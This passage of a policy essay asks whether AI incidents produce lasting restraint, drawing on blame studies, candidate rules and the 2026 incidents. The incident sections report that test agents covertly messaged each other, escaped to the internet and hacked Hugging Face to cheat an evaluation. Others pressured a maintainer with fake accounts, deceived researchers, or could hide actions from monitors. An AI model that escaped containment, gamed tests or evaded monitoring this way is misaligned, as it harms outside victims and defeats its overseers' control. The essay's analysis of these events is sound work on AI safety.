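Prosecutors treated the Arizona crash differently than the public did. In 2019 they decided that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

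In experiments, people divide blame largely according to who chose the harmful act. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told British and American participants about an AI system that got money by hacking bank accounts. In their second study, about 160 people read one of three versions and rated the AI and its user from 0 to 100.

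| Version of the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user ordered the AI to hack the accounts | 47 | 87 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 74 | 50 |
| The AI decided by itself to seek power, and hacked to get money for it | 73 | 49 |

The first row supports the framework's pessimism about misuse, since people mostly blamed the human who gave the order. The other two rows suggest that people would blame AI for the blackout. But participants blamed the AI no more for seeking power on its own than for choosing a bad way to carry out an innocent request. Many safety researchers consider power-seeking much more alarming. If the public sees the two as the same kind of fault, it may not draw the lesson those researchers expect.

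In another study, the story also included the company that had developed the AI. Participants saw the company as a major cause of the harm, whether it had ignored its safety tests or failed to run them. They then held the user less responsible, while their judgment of the AI hardly changed. This is encouraging for people who want rules for developers, but the public would have to hear what the developer did.

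Courts have a further difficulty, because an AI system can't pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors, each in two of four invented cases, including one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 36 percent assigned some fault to the AI in at least one.

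Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. One juror had given the AI 15 percent, the company 40, the user 35 and the victim 10. This juror then raised the user's share to 45 percent and the victim's to 25, and lowered the company's to 30.

If jurors had held the company responsible for its AI, they would have given the company all of the AI's share of the blame. In 73 percent of the judgments that had blamed the AI, they instead gave at least part of that share to the user or the victim. Much of this came from jurors raising everyone's share in proportion, but in 27 percent, the user or victim received more than a proportional increase would explain.

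After the blackout, much of the blame could similarly shift to the engineers on duty that night, or to the operator that bought the system. People would still say AI caused the blackout, but the penalties might give the AI's developer little reason to change.

Even if people blamed AI for a disaster, they might not know what went wrong. In 1967 a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal. NASA's engineers traced it to probable faults in the wiring and to the pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin, and changed the design. If Anyone Builds It contrasts this with AI companies, which can't trace a model's misbehavior to a particular fault and usually retrain it until the behavior becomes rarer. Without a diagnosis, a company would find it harder to convince people that it had fixed the problem, but legislators would also have no obvious fault to prohibit.

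### What people would ask for

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on whether news of an AI disaster changes the policies people support. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found more support for regulation among people who considered AI a high risk. A frightening disaster might therefore increase support, though the survey can't show that fear made those people favor regulation.

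Many Americans already worry about AI. In an October 2026 poll, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival. But Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humans.

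Americans mostly want safety rules. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June 2026 survey of likely voters, mandatory safety standards had more support than any alternative offered. Support for stopping AI development depends more on how the question is asked. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64 percent wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI, though the institute campaigns for such a pause.

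A disaster could also lead people to ask for narrower restrictions. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a forum post, says a disaster would let governments "respond to demonstrated failures", but the blackout would demonstrate only that AI had failed in control rooms.

Politicians can use an event to justify acting against a target they already had in mind. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of the September 2001 attacks, after which the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks. Politicians who already wanted a ban on superintelligence might use a minor AI disaster in the same way. But the weak connection between the attacks and Iraq later helped discredit the war, and a ban justified by the blackout might likewise lose support once people noticed that the grid system had been nowhere near superintelligence.

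People might not agree on what had happened. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, another forum post, argues that political groups now get such different information that they no longer respond to the same warning. A norm would be hard to build if half the country thought the blackout was sabotage.

### What a rule could forbid

The weapons taboos concern acts that people can recognize. A country has either exploded a nuclear weapon in a war or it hasn't. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out during the Cold War that "no gas" was a much simpler rule than "some gas", which would raise questions about how much, where and against whom.

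Almost nobody proposes banning all AI, so a rule would have to restrict something narrower, such as training models, releasing them, letting them act without human approval, or developing them beyond a certain level of ability.

| Candidate rule | What is unclear | How others would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| No decision to use nuclear weapons without a human | How much a human may rely on AI's advice | They probably wouldn't, before a launch |
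| No AI in sole charge of a power grid | Whether a human who approves everything is really in charge | Inspectors could check the controls and logs |
| No release of a frontier model before independent tests | Which models count and what they must pass | Easily for a public release, but not for use inside the company |
| No training above a set amount of computing power | Very little, though any number is arbitrary | Inspectors could find large data centers, but not small ones |
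| No superintelligence | Which abilities would count, and how to test for them | Possibly only from what the system did |

Some governments have already promised to follow the rule in the first row. On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Peru, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. No AI disaster led to either statement, so this is another case in which governments accepted a limit in advance.

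The limit was easy to accept. Neither president wanted a machine to make the most important decision of his life, and people were already horrified by nuclear weapons. There had also been a famous near miss in 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

The promise clearly requires a human to make the decision, but it is much less clear about what leads up to it. A president might have only minutes to respond to an attack. If AI had interpreted the radar signals, estimated the damage and ranked the options, the president could approve its recommendation without having time to question it. That would satisfy the promise but leave the president with little control.

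A breach would also be hard to detect. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated system for ordering a nuclear strike if an attack had killed its leaders. Most accounts say that officers in a bunker still had the final decision. The American public did not learn of the system until 1993. The Lima statement is not legally binding, has no inspections, and does not include Russia, which inherited Perimeter. Other governments could not condemn a country for handing the decision to AI unless they found out, and they might find out too late for condemnation to matter.

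A ban on superintelligence would forbid what many campaigners most fear. But it would be hard to tell when someone was about to break the ban, because nobody can measure a system's abilities before building it. Models also improve unevenly. A system might surpass every human at mathematics while still making mistakes that a child would avoid, and people could argue for years about whether it counted as superintelligence.

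Practical proposals therefore restrict the steps toward superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, ban some kinds of research, and track AI chips to catch violators. People could keep using today's safe applications. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress, would instead prohibit AI systems from having any of a list of "precursor" traits.

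A limit on computing power is clear, and for now inspectors could enforce much of it. But it is hard to imagine people being horrified by a training run that was 10 percent over the limit. The run would harm nobody that day, and the company could argue that the limit was out of date.

People can learn to take such precursors seriously. Enriched uranium in storage harms nobody either, yet governments are alarmed when a country enriches it close to weapons grade, because they understand what that country could do next. AI training could cause similar alarm if enough people came to believe that it led to catastrophe. A disaster might speed that up, but only if investigators could connect the harm to the scale of the training.

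### How AI differs from the bomb

Nuclear technology has a fairly clear boundary between peaceful and military uses, because power stations can run without bomb-grade uranium. Klyman and Piliero point out in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that AI has no such boundary, since the same system that helps chemists find new drugs could help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

AI also belongs mainly to private companies. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, while governments built two. A rule on AI would have to hold among many companies and, once someone released a model openly, among everyone who downloaded it, whereas the nuclear taboo has to hold only among the few leaders who control nuclear weapons.

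A norm might last even if many people could break it, as the incest taboo has. But that taboo doesn't need everyone to obey it, whereas one reckless company might be enough to build a dangerous superintelligence.

Going without nuclear weapons also takes nothing away from people's daily lives. But by June 2026 almost half of American adults had used AI chatbots, according to Nguyen and colleagues, and many companies had come to depend on AI. A narrow rule would be easier to defend because it would leave most of those uses alone, while a wider one would turn ordinary customers against restraint, much as drivers came to oppose cleaner air in Downs's account.

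For these reasons, Klyman and Piliero want governments to restrain conduct rather than lock down the technology. They cite a 1972 agreement under which American and Soviet warships stopped maneuvering dangerously near each other, while both countries kept their fleets. They also cite the Outer Space Treaty, which makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. A similar rule for AI would give each government a reason to control its own developers.

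Rules on conduct are probably the easiest for a disaster to produce, but they can still fail. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal each other's commercial secrets by hacking, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. Such rules, like any limits on how AI is used, also leave companies free to build more capable models.

Gradual change would make any of these rules harder to keep. IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview published by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, describes loss of control over AI as unlikely to happen overnight. After the blackout, grid operators might agree that a human must approve every AI decision. The next year they might let AI make small adjustments during storms, when people react too slowly. A few years later, the engineers might be approving hundreds of decisions an hour without reading them. Each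 change would save money and perhaps prevent an outage, and nobody could identify the day the operators broke the rule.

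## What the AI incidents of 2026 changed

The blackout is invented, but in July 2026 AI agents did break out of one company's test environment and attack another company. Nobody seems to have died in that incident or in the related ones that companies and governments disclosed over the next three months. These incidents show how companies, legislators and the public behaved once a danger that had mostly been a forecast started to happen, but they can't show what a catastrophe would do.

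### The break-in at Hugging Face

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test of how well several of OpenAI's models could hack. Each agent (a copy of a model working through a task on its own) was supposed to work separately from the others, without internet access. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may have had no solution, but the agents rarely gave up. They found a way to leave messages for each other, then a way onto the internet, and went looking for the answers.

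Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had data related to the test. Over several days from July 10, the agents ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and the credentials for its internal messaging system. In many cases, the agents did not need to do this even to cheat. They already had an answer that OpenAI's test would have accepted, but they believed the test would also check how they had found it.

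A few agents refused to join in, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical". Another hesitated until a fellow agent told it to go ahead.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked. It reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). OpenAI's security team noticed something wrong on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and told the public on July 21.

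The direct harm was small. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Booth notes that similar behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Companies don't usually volunteer such warnings, and Massengill's owner didn't after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths.

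OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realize what this meant. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the opening of a *New York Times* story about two employees who had told executives that the company was not monitoring its tests properly. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time.

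### The incidents that came to light afterward

Once people were looking for such incidents, they found more.

| Made public | What happened | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| July 30 | Anthropic's models hacked three organizations during tests | Unauthorized access |
| August 4 | Agents acted against real people during a British government test | None |
| August 5 | A Meta model reached the internet during a test and hacked a company | Unauthorized access |
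| September 18 | Google's Gemini had hacked three companies in May | Unauthorized access |
| September 24 | An OpenAI agent had entered an Australian health statistics website in June | No personal data taken |
| September 25 | OpenAI agents had used US government websites in unexpected ways, and agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried to hack another | The attempted hack failed |

Most of these dates come from Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety*. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

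The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, ran the British test. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it gives models internet access and turns off some safety filters to see what a criminal might do with them. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* counts 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, AISI (2026) reports, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

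People disagreed about whether to blame AI for the incidents. Ortutay reports that critics in the industry saw many of them as ordinary security lapses, which is a fair description of some. Anthropic later found a fourth incident of its own. It says that in all four, an outside company had built the test and connected it to the internet by mistake, while Claude had been told it was in a simulation.

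But AISI had deliberately connected its models to the internet. When it replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no part in the test, the model attacked just as often. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem but later concluded that its models had resorted to forbidden strategies to solve hard tasks.

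The two diagnoses call for different remedies. A company can fix a security lapse with better isolation and carry on training. If the fault lies in how models behave, better isolation contains the problem without fixing it, and the next model may be better at getting out.

### How long OpenAI held back

OpenAI restrained itself several times in the four months after the incident, and each time it then moved forward again.

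| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Late July | Stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then restarted them one by one |
| August 7 | Slowed the release of its next major model, Astra |
| August 18 | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run |
| September 3 | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| September 26 | Announced a pause in training its most advanced models |
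| September 28 | Dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October 1 | Resumed training, without internet access |
| November 17 | Released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |

The August pause applied to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success, and only to the latest models meant for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company used the time to secure its research systems and monitor more of its models' activity. The company estimated that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If a safety alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical boundary, staff are now expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

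OpenAI gave up money and time for these measures, so they were more than promises. But the incident doesn't explain all of them. OpenAI slowed Astra's release because early tests suggested the model might reach the "critical" level for hacking under the company's existing safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. So some of the restraint came from a threshold OpenAI had set before the incident, as the third view would predict.

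Such thresholds are easy to remove, though. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control. Axios quotes the company's reasoning, which concerned the effects of one developer pausing alone. Tan's model is based on the same fear, and Anthropic acted on it five months before the incident.

OpenAI started releasing GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing the delay. It may have made the model safe enough in that time. GPT-6 Sol and Luna followed later in September, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026).

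The second pause had a different cause. In September, despite all the work on security, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It connected to another company's chatbot, as 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026). OpenAI then set teams of agents to look for ways out of its training environment, and they found flaws in nearly every service still connected to the outside.

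Most news stories made this pause sound longer than it was. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, five days after announcing the pause, but did not say so until October 23. The pause covered both the training of its most advanced models and the company's own use of them, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

The pause has ended, but the condition for resuming is still in force. OpenAI says it will train frontier models without internet access until it considers its safeguards good enough. The rule is clear and probably makes training slower or less useful, but OpenAI decides when to end it. Outsiders also can't yet confirm that the training environment is secure. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organizations, found several other flaws in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in 2026. One would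 have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had fixed the flaws affecting its main safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of OpenAI giving something up. The company had expected to release the model in October, and it was much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But in tests it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things nobody asked it to do. OpenAI told Ha (2026, *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns*) that "it didn't quite meet the bar". Ortutay describes the release as delayed rather than canceled, but seven weeks later the difference hardly mattered because customers could use GPT-6.2 Astra instead. By OpenAI's account, that model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure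 whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

No other leading company seems to have announced a comparable pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argues that pacing means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than waiting a fixed period. By that measure, five days could be long enough. But the company that wants to release the model also decides how much time is enough, and Axios expected market pressure to influence that decision. Several leaders of OpenAI's safety work had recently left.

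### What people criticized

Jurkovich's test for a norm is how people treat those who break it. After July, people criticized OpenAI mostly for losing control of its agents and being slow to explain how it happened.

Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies were demanding more details within three days of the disclosure. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency", including enough information for others to study the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. In September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach in Australia.

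Companies responded to this pressure. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported the results of a search of more than 141,000 of its own test runs. It later had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company promised a detailed analysis of its own incidents and AISI's. Google was slower, confirming its hacks from May only after a *Wall Street Journal* reporter asked about them.

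A norm may therefore be starting to form that developers should keep dangerous tests isolated and admit it quickly when a model escapes. This would be a useful safety rule, but it wouldn't forbid training more powerful models. Some campaigners already condemned anyone who trained such models, but the incidents don't seem to have made companies or governments join them. OpenAI received far more criticism for what its agents did at Hugging Face than for releasing GPT-6 Astra six weeks later.

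Some of the reaction favored acceleration. On July 27, less than a week after the disclosure, dozens of companies led by the chipmaker Nvidia formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop AI tools for cyberdefense. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that many of the same companies had just signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. They had reason to worry about a ban, because these models were three to six months behind the ones that attacked Hugging Face, and users can sometimes remove their safeguards.

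The victim also wanted more AI. Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build defenses. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* forecast a similar response to a cyberattack, and the demand for AI defenses arose here even though the attackers were AI agents acting without orders.

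### What governments did

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI. The incident must have helped the letter get attention. But organizing so many signatures probably took more than a week, and the signers were mainly concerned about automated AI development.

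Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Dario Amodei's September call for a slowdown. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law with five main parts:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their frontier models.
- Outsiders would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- The government could block a training run that was too risky.
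- Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Amodei opposes a general pause, so even this plan would mostly create safety rules. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the biggest companies would get rules that suited them. The objection is partly right, since Amodei's company could afford the assessments more easily than a small competitor. But it applies much less to a government power to block training, which would mainly affect the largest companies.

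Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Besides banning superintelligence, it would pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. Congress also does not seem to have passed the AI Kill Switch Act, which a story on Representative Lieu's office website discussed in August among lawmakers' responses to the incidents. In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority for the next Congress. In early December Sanders was still asking the Senate for a pause.

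By then, no government seems to have adopted a binding limit on frontier AI because of the incidents. Several laws came into force or moved forward during these months, which can make it look as if the incidents led to such limits.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Connection to the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January; requires safety frameworks and incident reports | None: it came first |
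| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027; requires incident reports within 72 hours | None: the governor signed it in December 2025 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July; requires annual independent audits from 2028 | Very little: legislators had already written it |
| European Union's AI Act | In force since 2024; power to fine developers of general-purpose models due from August 2026 | None: the dates were already in the law |
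| China's export controls on 23 AI technologies | Draft published in October; exporters must register in the meantime | Unclear: mostly about trade and rivalry, though officials also mentioned misuse |

The Illinois law is the easiest to mistake for a consequence of the break-in, because the governor signed it in the same month. It is the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The Chinese controls bind exporters, but they restrict who gets the technology abroad rather than what companies can build at home. Britain, whose own institute had an incident, seems to have adopted no binding rule in response.

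The incidents may still make the existing laws matter more. A New York official who receives an incident report in 2027 will probably take it more seriously than one would have in 2025. Legislators elsewhere can also copy these laws, and the idea of mandatory incident reports predates 2026.

The most concrete new arrangement was voluntary. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it would give six people from METR access much like that of Anthropic's own employees. They can publish their findings, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask these organizations to delay publication.

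METR had been reviewing OpenAI's systems before the summer, so the incidents probably sped up a change that had already begun. Fudenberg and Koh suggested embedding evaluators to catch violations sooner. But, as with FEMA's Project Impact, nobody is legally required to continue the arrangement, and a new chief executive could cancel it.

### Attention and opinion

The Hugging Face incident stayed in the news much longer than Pew's "one week wonders". Ortutay's timeline has seven entries in the ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. On September 23, Altman attended a UN Security Council meeting on AI. Nobody seems to have counted the stories since then, so it is hard to say how far attention had fallen by December.

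The story lasted because companies kept searching their records and finding earlier incidents, and because a model escaped again in September. Investigators of an oil spill, by contrast, don't normally discover that the same company and three of its competitors had also spilled oil that spring.

People did not agree on what the incident meant, despite the long coverage. Platformer's late-July column *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the incident's implications.

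Polls are less useful than they look, because pollsters asked different questions before and after July.

| When | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Whether more AI in daily life made Americans more concerned than excited (Pew) | 38% more concerned |
| August 2023 | The same | 52% |
| June 2025 | The same | 50% |
| Autumn 2025 | Whether they wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI (Future of Life Institute) | 64% did |
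| October 2026 | Whether AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders) | 64% thought so |

The incidents may not explain the last row, because most Americans were probably uneasy about the pace of AI before anyone had heard of the break-in. Without a survey that repeated the same question in, say, June, August and November, we can't tell whether what happened in July changed opinion.

Pew's figures show one notable jump, between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT came out and people could see for themselves what AI could do. No disaster happened in that period. The increase lasted at least two years, unlike the rise in support for gun laws after Uvalde.

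### How durable the restraint looks

The record is mixed on the first test, whether restraint holds when a company would gain by breaking it. OpenAI gave up a model that was nearly ready to sell, and it accepted slower research and high monitoring costs. But it never stopped for long enough to lose its place among the leading companies, and its largest delay, to the training run that was on hold in August, has no public end date. The rule most worth watching is the one that keeps models off the internet during training, because if a competitor trains a better agent by letting it use the internet, OpenAI will have to choose between keeping the rule and keeping its position.

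It is far too early to apply the second test, because everyone who made these decisions still remembers July 2026. Lock-in can be judged now, and there is little of it so far. The new monitoring teams and embedded evaluators could become routine in the industry, as INPO's inspections did among nuclear utilities. But INPO had decades in which reactors changed slowly, while OpenAI went through three versions of its main model in the autumn of 2026 alone, one of which it never released.

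The third test is whether restraint survives violations. When a model got onto the internet again in September, OpenAI treated this as unacceptable, stopped training and tightened the rule. That is a good sign, though OpenAI was enforcing its own standard on itself. The evidence would be stronger if a company lost customers, staff or contracts because it had been careless with a model and other people thought it should have known better.

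The incidents are also a poor test of whether a *single* disaster is enough. They came as a series, more like California's earthquakes than like the elixir, and OpenAI's September pause followed the second escape rather than the first. If these habits last, repetition may be much of the reason. And because nobody died, someone who expects a catastrophe to produce a ban can reasonably say that these incidents weren't a catastrophe. Even after the elixir, a law took nine months to pass, and by early December less than five months had passed since the break-in at Hugging Face.
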